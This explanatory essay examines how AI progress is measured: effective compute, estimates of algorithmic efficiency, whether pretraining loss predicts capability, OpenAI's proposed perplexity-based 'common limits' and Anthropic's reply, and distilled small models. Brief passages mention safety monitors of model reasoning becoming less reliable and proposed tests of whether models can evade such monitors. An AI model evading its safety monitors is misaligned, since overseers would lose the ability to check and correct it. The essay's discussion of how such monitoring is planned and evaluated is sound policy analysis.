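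The idea of effective compute began with a narrower question, when Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 that amount had fallen 44-fold, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). Hernandez and Brown held the task and the level of performance fixed, so their figure applies only to that task.

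*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) applied compute-equivalent gains to improvements made after pretraining, so that they could be compared with a larger training run. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which Ho also led, extended the approach to hundreds of language models. It estimated that methods had become about 22,000 times as efficient over roughly a decade, with efficiency nearly tripling each year. Physical compute grew about ten million-fold, so effective compute grew more than a hundred billion-fold.

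Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) then used effective compute to forecast AGI, counting the powers of ten gained since GPT-2 and projecting the trend forward. Some developers also used it in their safety policies to decide when a model needed new tests.

### How fast do methods improve?

Ho and colleagues estimated the rate from the capability numbers behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that

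capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

where *k* is how much capability a given increase in compute buys and *b* is the quality of the methods. To estimate *k*, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family the models differ in size but share the same methods, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. The average *k* was 0.168.

Among leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. To get the same rise from compute alone, a developer would need about 6 times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)). The compute needed to reach a fixed capability therefore fell about sixfold each year.

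This figure depends heavily on *k*. The Llama 2 models alone give about 4 and the Llama 3.1 models about 20, and the full range is 1 (no progress) to 50. Leading models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year in total, so by the central estimate, slightly more than half the gain came from better methods.

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models on less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and he says public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. Overestimating a model's compute makes its methods look less efficient than they are, so this also affects outside estimates of efficiency. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

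Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 3× to 60× per year, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). The highest comes from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. The resulting estimate of 16× to 60× per year includes post-training and measures how quickly developers catch up with a level that someone has already reached, which may be easier than reaching it first.

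Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three estimates of roughly three- or fourfold improvement a year, and argues that two concern training efficiency while the third concerns the cost of running a finished model.

Epoch AI's best guess is that training methods, across all stages of training, become 10 times as efficient each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. At 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient, but the two designs don't look different enough to explain that. Either the estimates are too high, or something other than a steady supply of new algorithms accounts for much of the gain.

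### The condition for a single axis

Let *T* be training compute and *A* the efficiency of the methods. Effective compute puts progress on one axis if

performance on task *i* = g_i(*A* × *T*)

for every task. Each task can have its own rising curve g_i, because some tasks are harder than others. But compute and methods can affect performance only through their product, and *A* has to be the same number for every task and at every scale. This is the separability condition.

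The condition does not hold exactly. If it did, two models with equal effective compute would perform equally well on every task, and a model with more would outperform one with less on every task. But GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 in maths and behind it in software engineering. The condition could still be nearly true, with multipliers that vary only a little.

### Gains that grow with scale

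Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the multiplier stays the same as training runs get larger. They trained small language models, undid one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute each model then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The product of the separate gains was 21.7, but the combined gain was only 7.9, so even at one scale, multiplying the multipliers for individual methods doesn't reliably give the multiplier for the whole set.

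They also compared the Transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the size of training runs in 2017, they projected that the LSTM would need about 77 times as much.

They estimate that the improvements together made 2023 methods about 3,360 times as efficient as the LSTM at 2023 compute levels, but less than 100 times as efficient in very small training runs. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the larger gain came from two changes, the move to the Transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more training text. Much of the apparent progress from new ideas may therefore come from a few old ones whose benefit grows as developers use more compute.

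If only performance on one task matters, effective compute still puts models on one axis. We can ask how much compute an LSTM would have needed to match each model, and the answers will rank the models correctly. But the distances between models depend on the method we choose as the reference.

Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever-larger Transformers that use "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at about 2 relative to ordinary Transformers. Both baselines put the same models in the same order, but if physical compute rises 4.1-fold a year, as it has for notable models, effective compute rises 6.7-fold a year measured against LSTMs and 4.1-fold measured against ordinary Transformers.

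The largest of these numbers are uncertain because the networks had at most 29 million parameters and the projection to 2023 spans about five orders of magnitude in compute. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the totals could be sensitive to how well LSTMs scale, which few people have studied. The basic finding is more believable than the exact figures, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* had already noted that older designs can be more efficient than Transformers at small scales.

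Comparing each model with recent methods makes the problem much smaller. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies already do this, and gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model on 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another on 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would take 10^26 FLOP, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. If the company tested the new methods at 10^25 FLOP instead, they might match what the old ones achieve with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would make them look 2.5 times as efficient. The two figures are fairly close because compute grew only threefold between the models, whereas a comparison with an LSTM spans many powers of ten in compute.

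### Gains that differ between tasks

Using a recent reference method doesn't solve the problem of multipliers that differ from task to task. For example, a technique used by model X might be worth 10 times the compute on maths but only 1.5 times on writing, compared with the reference method used by model Y.

| | Training compute | Effective compute for maths | Effective compute for writing |
|---|---|---|---|
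| Model X | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 | 7.5 × 10^25 |
| Model Y | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 |

X has two values of effective compute, one above Y's and one below. If we average X's two multipliers by taking the square root of their product, we get 3.9, which gives an effective compute of about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP. That makes X and Y look almost equal, although X is 2.5 times ahead in maths and Y is 2.7 times ahead in writing. Giving maths slightly more weight would put X first, so measuring progress in FLOP still requires choosing weights.

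Reasoning training raises effective compute by different amounts on different tasks. Epoch AI estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's compute-equivalent gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet was four times as large on a maths contest as on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI reportedly found that o1-preview was hardly better than GPT-4o at personal writing and editing, which implies a gain of about 1, equivalent to almost no extra compute. Reasoning models also did little better on a creative-writing benchmark.

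These estimates are rough. Epoch AI had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, and its individual results ranged from 1 to 100. Scores improved on most of the benchmarks it examined, and only about 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no benefit. But since benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, the share of real work that benefits little could be higher.

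The gain also depends on how long the model is allowed to think. With extended thinking on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as much text before finishing, and Epoch AI attributes roughly half of its gain to this longer output and half to training. The same trained model can therefore have several values of effective compute on a single test.

*What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) guesses that methods were improving by about 4.5 times a year on practical tasks such as software engineering, but by less than 3 times a year on pretraining loss, because developers had shifted their attention to reinforcement learning and better data. After three years at those rates, the total gain would be about 91 times on the practical tasks and less than 27 times on loss.

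*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure for loss that fits this guess. The training needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.6-fold a year. This is well below the central estimates of 6-fold and 10-fold a year based on broader capabilities, but some of the difference may come from scale, because GPT-2 was a small model.

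Better data probably make the multipliers more uneven. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares open methods and data sets from 2019 to 2025 and attributes a 12-fold gain in efficiency to data and a 3.7-fold gain to changes in the model and its training. Epoch AI points out that developers increasingly choose or generate text for the tasks they want models to do well on. A collection of worked maths problems should help more with maths than with fiction, whereas a faster way to train any network could help with both.

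### When a rough index is enough

People can forecast with effective compute even if the condition doesn't hold exactly, but they need the multipliers for different tasks to move together, so that a year of progress on one task goes with a predictable amount of progress on the others.

Suppose that each year physical compute grows fourfold, while methods become 5 times as efficient for maths and 1.5 times as efficient for writing. Effective compute then grows 20-fold a year for maths and sixfold for writing. Neither is the single correct growth rate, but both trends are steady, so a forecaster who knows how much one has grown can calculate the other.

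Recent trends fit this approach fairly well. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, note that training compute and METR's time horizon both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. The split between compute and methods also looks similar for workplace tasks and benchmarks. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) measured how much time newer models saved people on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, and attributed 56% of the improvement to compute and 44% to methods. Ho and colleagues' figures imply a little under half for compute on benchmarks, but the difference means little given the errors in both estimates.

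The approach becomes less reliable when the mix of compute and methods changes. In the example, if physical compute stopped growing and methods kept improving, effective compute would grow fivefold a year for maths and 1.5-fold for writing. Measured in powers of ten, that is 54% of the previous growth rate for maths but only 23% for writing. A forecaster who used the old relationship to predict writing from maths would expect far too much progress in writing.

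The mix of compute and methods behind AI progress may already be changing. Kaplan credits methods with most of the recent gains, and Epoch AI observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Cunningham and colleagues model AI that speeds up AI research, separating the "narrow" capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the "broad" ones that matter to the wider economy. They show that, in an extreme case, better algorithms could keep accelerating the narrow capabilities without doing the same for the broad ones.

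## Does pretraining loss predict what a model can do?

Researchers measure pretraining loss directly on the base model, before post-training, using text the model hasn't seen. They don't need exam questions or marking rules, or the estimate of training efficiency that effective compute depends on. If abilities followed the loss closely, it could serve as a single scale for capability. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using it as one in November 2026.

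### Calculating the loss

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. Researchers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". They do the same for every token in the text, take minus the natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

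loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A token given a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and the amount added grows large as the probability approaches 0.

Suppose a model gives three successive tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative natural logs of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the loss is their average, 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, which here is 4, so many writers call the loss "log-perplexity". A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose between four equally likely tokens.

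A good predictor can also compress text. An efficient code gives shorter codewords to more likely tokens. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that the ideal length for a token of probability *p* is −log₂ *p* bits. The three tokens above need 1, 2 and 3 bits, or 2 bits each on average, which is the loss of 1.39 divided by ln 2. Halving a model's loss would halve the size of the compressed file.

Predicting text well sometimes takes real ability. After "17 × 24 =", a model that can multiply will give a high probability to 408. But most tokens can be predicted from grammar and common knowledge alone, so a new skill may hardly change the average loss. If one token in a thousand depends on multiplication, and the model's probability for those tokens rises from 1% to 99%, the loss falls by less than 0.005.

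### Early evidence that abilities follow the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes with the same data, architecture and tokenizer. A small model trained on more text could reach the same loss as a large model trained on less. Models with the same loss got about the same benchmark scores, whatever their size. On some tests, including MMLU and school arithmetic, models scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

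These models were all trained on the same data, so they had little chance to develop different strengths. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test on about 30 public models from different developers. They measured how many bits per character each model needed to compress web text, code and mathematical papers, and compared this with its scores on knowledge, coding and maths benchmarks. The correlation was about −0.95 in each area, meaning that models that compressed text better generally scored higher.

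That is strong evidence that base models that predict text better also tend to be more capable, but weaker evidence that capability is a single quantity, because Huang and colleagues matched each group of benchmarks with its own kind of text. Both studies came out before developers began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason.

### Forecasting from benchmark scores instead

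Developers rarely publish their losses. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found a way to make similar forecasts from the public benchmark scores of about 100 models. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect the models' scores on standard benchmarks and extract the principal components. Three components accounted for about 97% of the variance, and the first alone for about 80%.
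2. Group the models into families that share a training method, such as Llama 2. Within a family, each component rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute.
3. Choose a harder task, and use the results of weaker models to find the weighted sum of components that best fits the log-odds of success.
4. Apply the same formula to stronger models.

This imaginary example uses only one component, *S*. In family L, *S* = 2 log₁₀(compute) − 44, and in family M, *S* = 2 log₁₀(compute) − 43. With 10^23 FLOP, a model has an *S* of 2 in L and 3 in M, whose methods are more efficient.

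If the log-odds of success on a hard task are 1.5*S* − 6, models with an *S* of 2, 3 and 5 succeed 5%, 18% and 82% of the time. Someone who had seen only the weakest models might think the ability appeared suddenly, although the success rate rises smoothly with *S*.

Ruan and colleagues used results from weaker models to predict fairly accurately how well GPT-4 would do as an agent. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods for making this kind of prediction. Some predicted a benchmark score directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted an overall measure, such as the first principal component or a chess-style rating based on people's judgements, and then used it to predict the score.

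The success of Ruan's method suggests that a few numbers contain most of the information in benchmark scores, but it took three components to capture nearly all of it. Compute ranked the models correctly only when they belonged to the same family.

### Where the predictions fail

A lower loss doesn't guarantee a better score on any particular test. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data on 46 tasks and found that performance followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes to an experiment, such as measuring the loss on a different text, could change the pattern completely.

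Part of the reason is that a multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 30% and no wrong answer more than 25%, so it gets the question right. A later model gives the right answer 40% but one wrong answer 45%. Its loss on the right answer is lower, at 0.92 instead of 1.20, but it gets the question wrong.

Averages over many questions can mislead in the same way. For example, model A answers nine out of ten yes-or-no questions correctly, giving the right answer a probability of 60% on those nine and 40% on the other one. Its loss is 0.55. Model B answers only eight correctly, giving the right answer 95% on those and 30% on the other two. Its loss is lower, at 0.28, because it is much more confident when it is right.

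In 2026, researchers proved a general result of this kind for Transformers. If a model predicts at least one sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that it gets wrong while its perplexity stays very low. They also worked out when the less accurate of two models has the lower perplexity. A more confident model has the lower perplexity only if it is also sufficiently more accurate. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are, so it is compatible with the strong correlations that Huang and colleagues found.

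### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of 13 base models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured all the losses on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Developers almost never release such figures, and Pachocki wrote that these would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. He thought agreeing on shared safety measures was urgent enough to publish them anyway.

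He argued that surprising new capabilities come mainly from progress in compression, so a measure based on perplexity could be a shared benchmark for general intelligence. He wrote that this measure would work no matter how much of the development process AI had taken over. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his prediction of "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. At that loss, perplexity is close to 2, so the model is about as uncertain about each token as someone calling a coin toss.

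Pachocki then proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. His example of a milestone was a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, which he expects to become less reliable as models improve. After meeting the milestone, developers would set the next limit.

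A developer might know that its next model will have a loss of 0.69 without knowing whether the model will be able to run a cyberattack. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where on the chart.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki himself named this problem and three others: losses are hard to compare between companies, they don't reflect progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go.

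We don't know the lowest possible loss, so we can't tell how much of the avoidable error a given improvement removes. No model can predict text perfectly, since a programmer could reasonably have chosen a different variable name. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code is 0.50, a fall from 0.90 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error. If it is 0.65, the same fall would remove 80%.

### The fall since early 2026

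In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed OpenAI's figures for METR and fitted two straight lines to the released models' losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The annual fall in perplexity went from about 2% to about 14%.

Thirteen models are a small sample for locating a bend in the curve, and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI acknowledges measuring the losses on a small amount of text. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured the losses. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

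The bend, if it is real, may reflect OpenAI catching up after a delay rather than research itself becoming seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a large stock of unused computing power all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026, close to when the line bends, as two years of research coming to fruition. gw considers this the leading explanation and thinks METR should have discussed it. It seems at least as likely as a lasting acceleration. If it is right, OpenAI's progress should slow once it has caught up, which a lasting acceleration would not predict.

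Measured capability has also risen while pretraining loss stayed almost the same. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose from about 126 to 152 between the same two models. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5.

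The timing also differs between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both speedups came from the arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning.

In a research note of 5 December, METR suggested that the loss may bend in 2026 while the indexes don't because models differ in how well they use additional output (described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers a benchmark question, whereas the loss measures each prediction without any such working. METR presents this as a hypothesis and reviewed the note less thoroughly than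 its usual reports.

### Equal loss, unequal capability

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December and published the company's own loss curve. He shares Pachocki's aim of pacing development, but he thinks the main problem is that pretraining loss can't reflect anything a model learns after pretraining. His examples, reported in Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), use Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The last column adds Epoch AI's public scores from around the end of 2025.

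| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal to the next two | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal | 133 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal | 140 | 141.6 |

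(Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The losses of the Claude models aren't comparable with those of the OpenAI models.)

Kaplan used Anthropic's index, but the public scores are within about two points of it for every model, so his argument doesn't depend on Anthropic's way of measuring.

From GPT-4o to o3, the loss hardly changed, but the index rose by 22 points. By comparison, GPT-4o was only about 10 points ahead of GPT-3.5 on the public index. Raschka's account of training helps explain this. In his view, pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply the knowledge to a task. Two finished models built on equally good base models can therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

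GPT-4.5 is stronger evidence against a single scale based on loss, because its loss is clearly lower than o3's but its capability score is also lower. Random error is unlikely to explain the difference in scores, since Epoch AI's intervals for the two models don't overlap (131.4 to 139.3 for GPT-4.5 and 143.9 to 148.9 for o3). A limit set between the two models' losses would have let a developer train o3 but not the less capable GPT-4.5.

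Yet GPT-4.5 also fits a weaker claim, Kaplan's view that loss tends to give a "lower bound" on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. Neither it nor GPT-4o reasons at length before answering, but GPT-4.5 has a lower loss and scores 10 points higher. A good base model will be fairly capable after ordinary post-training, and reinforcement learning can take it much further. One pair of models is weak evidence, though, and OpenAI released GPT-4.5 nine months after GPT-4o, so its post-training had probably improved too.

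### Why companies' losses aren't comparable

Even before post-training, losses from different companies are hard to compare. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens the text is split into. That number varies with the tokeniser, the program that does the splitting, and companies can use different ones.

Suppose two models predict a passage of 1,000 characters equally well, so that the terms −ln *p* add up to 200 for each.

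| | Tokens in the passage | Loss per token | Loss per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 200 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Model B | 250 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

With a common limit of 0.90 per token, B would already have crossed it and A would not. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic is in B's position, because its tokeniser uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. A simple rule based on loss per token would make Anthropic's models seem closer to the limit than they were. Several people at OpenAI quickly replied that they hadn't proposed a specific rule and that adjusting for tokeniser differences was easy.

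They are right that dividing by the number of characters removes the problem, and Huang and colleagues had already done this in 2024. Davidmanheim complains that a company trying in good faith to reach a common rule shouldn't leave others to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

The same problem may affect OpenAI's own curve, since OpenAI changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokeniser has a larger vocabulary and tends to split text into fewer pieces, which raises the loss per token. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, GPT-4o improved on GPT-4 by more than the curve shows, and part of the curve's flat stretch comes from the change of tokeniser.

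Differences in training data are harder to deal with. Patel and Han chose not to compare data sets by loss on a fixed text, because a model's training data affects how well it predicts that particular text. They used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead and accepted noisier results. OpenAI and Anthropic currently each measure loss on their own text, so, as Kaplan notes, outsiders can compare the shapes of their loss curves but not the levels. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test text. Everyone could then measure loss on the same text, but a developer whose training data resembled it would still have an advantage.

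### What would happen under a limit

If a limit depends on the loss, developers have a reason to make the loss look worse than it should. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to every token containing that letter, so its loss would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

An auditor would notice that, but subtler methods might work. If a developer made one token in 200 about 22,000 times less likely, the model's loss would rise by 0.05, almost twice the gap between o3 and GPT-4.5. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly retrain models to bring out any hidden ability. They also think it may sometimes be unclear what counts as cheating, for example if a company switches from next-token prediction to another training objective. In a comment on Davidmanheim's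 post, Zach Stein-Perlman calls perplexity easy to manipulate, and Davidmanheim replies that most other measures would be easier to manipulate.

Kaplan also objects that developers who follow the rule honestly, and so can't improve pretraining, can put more effort into reinforcement learning, perhaps with smaller base models. He thinks this could be more dangerous than the training it replaces. Larsen and colleagues consider it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing base models into an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers. That AI could then help build more capable ones without crossing the limit.

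Developers could also keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them. If a company later broke the limit on loss, or everyone agreed to relax it, capabilities could jump. Larsen and colleagues still support such a limit, because it would gain time and developers could add other rules later, but they would prefer one that also restricts research on better methods.

Kaplan proposes tracking several things instead of relying on loss. Faisal lists these as a capability score for the finished model (such as the ECI), tests of whether the model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors inside the companies would check the results. The capability score would reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, but it is still a single number with the weighting and scale problems of any index. Kaplan describes his evidence as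 preliminary and says there is no established science of alignment yet.

### What loss can put in order

Loss ranks base models by how well they predict a particular text, provided everyone uses the same text and corrects for differences between tokenisers. It is a better scale than the ECI in one respect, because each fall of 0.1 per character saves the same number of bits and is therefore an equal improvement in prediction. But nobody has shown that equal falls in loss are equal gains in capability, and the fact that learning a rare skill such as multiplication has only a small effect on loss suggests that they aren't.

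The ranking also depends on which text is used to measure loss, just as a benchmark average depends on the mix of tests. OpenAI measured loss only on code, so its curve is much better evidence about programming than about writing or medicine.

Among models with similar post-training, lower pretraining loss usually goes with higher scores across many tests, as Du and Huang and their colleagues found. Loss therefore helps a developer choose which base model to develop further. For finished models with different amounts of reinforcement learning, ranking them by loss can be badly wrong, and outsiders usually don't know how much each model received.

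## Can a small or specialised model exceed what its training compute suggests?

A small model can do much better than its training compute suggests if its developer trained it on a stronger model's answers, or if it only has to do one kind of task. Training compute leaves out what the model learned from the stronger one, and it doesn't show whether the training covered every subject or only one.

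### How distillation works

Distillation means training a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) describes a version in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is" and the teacher scores "Canberra" 6, "Sydney" 4 and "banana" 0. Raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total gives probabilities of 87.9%, 11.9% and 0.2%.

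Trained networks tend to put nearly all the probability on one answer, and *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) notes that such probabilities may be less informative. Developers therefore divide the network's scores by a number above 1, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities become 70.5% for the correct answer, 25.9% for Sydney and 3.5% for banana. The student can learn from these that Sydney is a much better wrong answer than banana, which it could not learn from the correct answer alone.

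The student's training then minimises a combination of two errors:

loss = (1 − *w*) × *L*(true) + *w* × *T*² × *L*(teacher)

*L*(true) is the ordinary loss on the correct answers. *L*(teacher) is −Σ *q*ₖ ln *p*ₖ, where *q*ₖ is the teacher's softened probability for token *k* and *p*ₖ is the student's at the same temperature, *T*. The developer chooses the weight *w*. Softening shrinks the second term's effect on the student by a factor of about *T*², so the formula multiplies that term by *T*².

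A simpler method needs only the teacher's text. The teacher writes out solutions to many problems, and the student learns to predict those solutions token by token, as in pretraining. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method in January 2025 to make small versions of its reasoning model R1. According to *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025), DeepSeek used about 800,000 curated examples.

This last step takes very little compute. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so if the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP for a student with 1.5 billion parameters. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second could do that in ten hours at full speed. By contrast, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the teacher's reinforcement learning and the data for it took 147,000 chip-hours, on top of pretraining. The student's training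 compute includes none of those hours, because that computation changed the teacher's weights and the student received only the resulting text.

### DeepSeek's small models

The table compares three of the students with their teacher and with two commercial models that don't reason at length before answering. AIME is a maths contest for high-school students, MATH-500 is another set of maths problems, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming-contest problems. The last column is a plain average of the four scores.

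| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 41.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 16.0 | 78.3 | 65.0 | 38.9 | 49.6 |
| Student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 40.9 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 58.8 |
| Student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 71.6 |
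| R1, the teacher, 671 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 78.6 |

The smallest student beat both commercial models at maths with less than a four-hundredth of its teacher's parameters. In a more controlled comparison, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter base model with large-scale reinforcement learning instead of a teacher's solutions. That version scored 47.0 on AIME, against 72.6 for the distilled one, and was also behind on the other three tests. For a model of this size, training on a strong teacher's solutions worked better than trial and error and needed far less computing power.

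Later results suggest that even fewer examples may be enough. *Thinking with DistilQwen* (November 2025) describes students trained on 105,000 examples. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 70.0 on AIME and 62.1 on GPQA Diamond, almost the same as DeepSeek's student of that size.

Reinforcement learning can also improve a student after distillation. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists models that other developers made this way from DeepSeek's students. One, built from the 1.5-billion-parameter student, scored 43.1 on AIME, up from the student's 28.9. Another, built from the 32-billion-parameter student, scored 79.7, level with R1.

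The students' success at maths comes only partly from the teacher. The two smallest in the table started from Qwen2.5-Math, a family of models already specialised in maths. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested these models and found that the smaller base model scored 11.3 on AIME 2024 before distillation, about the same as GPT-4o, and 28.7 after it. The students also write long solutions, up to 32,768 tokens, so part of their advantage comes from the compute used to answer, which isn't included in training compute either.

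### The same average with different strengths

GPT-4o and the smallest student have almost the same average, 41.7 and 40.9, but the student scores about 20 points higher on AIME and 16 points lower on both science questions and programming. The student's 33.8 on GPQA Diamond, the science test, is not far above the 25 expected from guessing.

The small models probably lack knowledge more than reasoning. A worked solution can teach a method that applies to thousands of problems, whereas a fact about one chemical helps only with questions about that chemical. A small network also has room for fewer facts. DeepSeek didn't report factual recall for its distilled models, so the best available comparison is with o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI that may or may not be distilled. On AIME, o1-mini scored 63.6 and GPT-4o scored 9.3. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, o1-mini scored 7.0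 and GPT-4o scored 38.2.

Students might also do worse on problems unlike their teacher's examples, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the retest, the 7-billion-parameter student fell from 52.3 on AIME 2024 to 39.0 on AIME 2025, which came out after the model's release. DeepSeek took its maths training problems from contests before 2023 and filtered out copies of test questions, though it acknowledges that paraphrases could have slipped through. However, each score has an error of about 6 points, and the 2025 contest may have been harder, since the undistilled base model's score fell too, by 12 points.

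### A puzzle solver with seven million parameters

Distilled models are still general-purpose, though their abilities are uneven. A system built for one kind of problem can be far smaller. The Tiny Recursive Model, described in *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), has 7 million parameters, less than 1/200 as many as DeepSeek's smallest distilled model. It solves grid puzzles, including those in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which require working out a rule from a few examples and applying it to a new grid.

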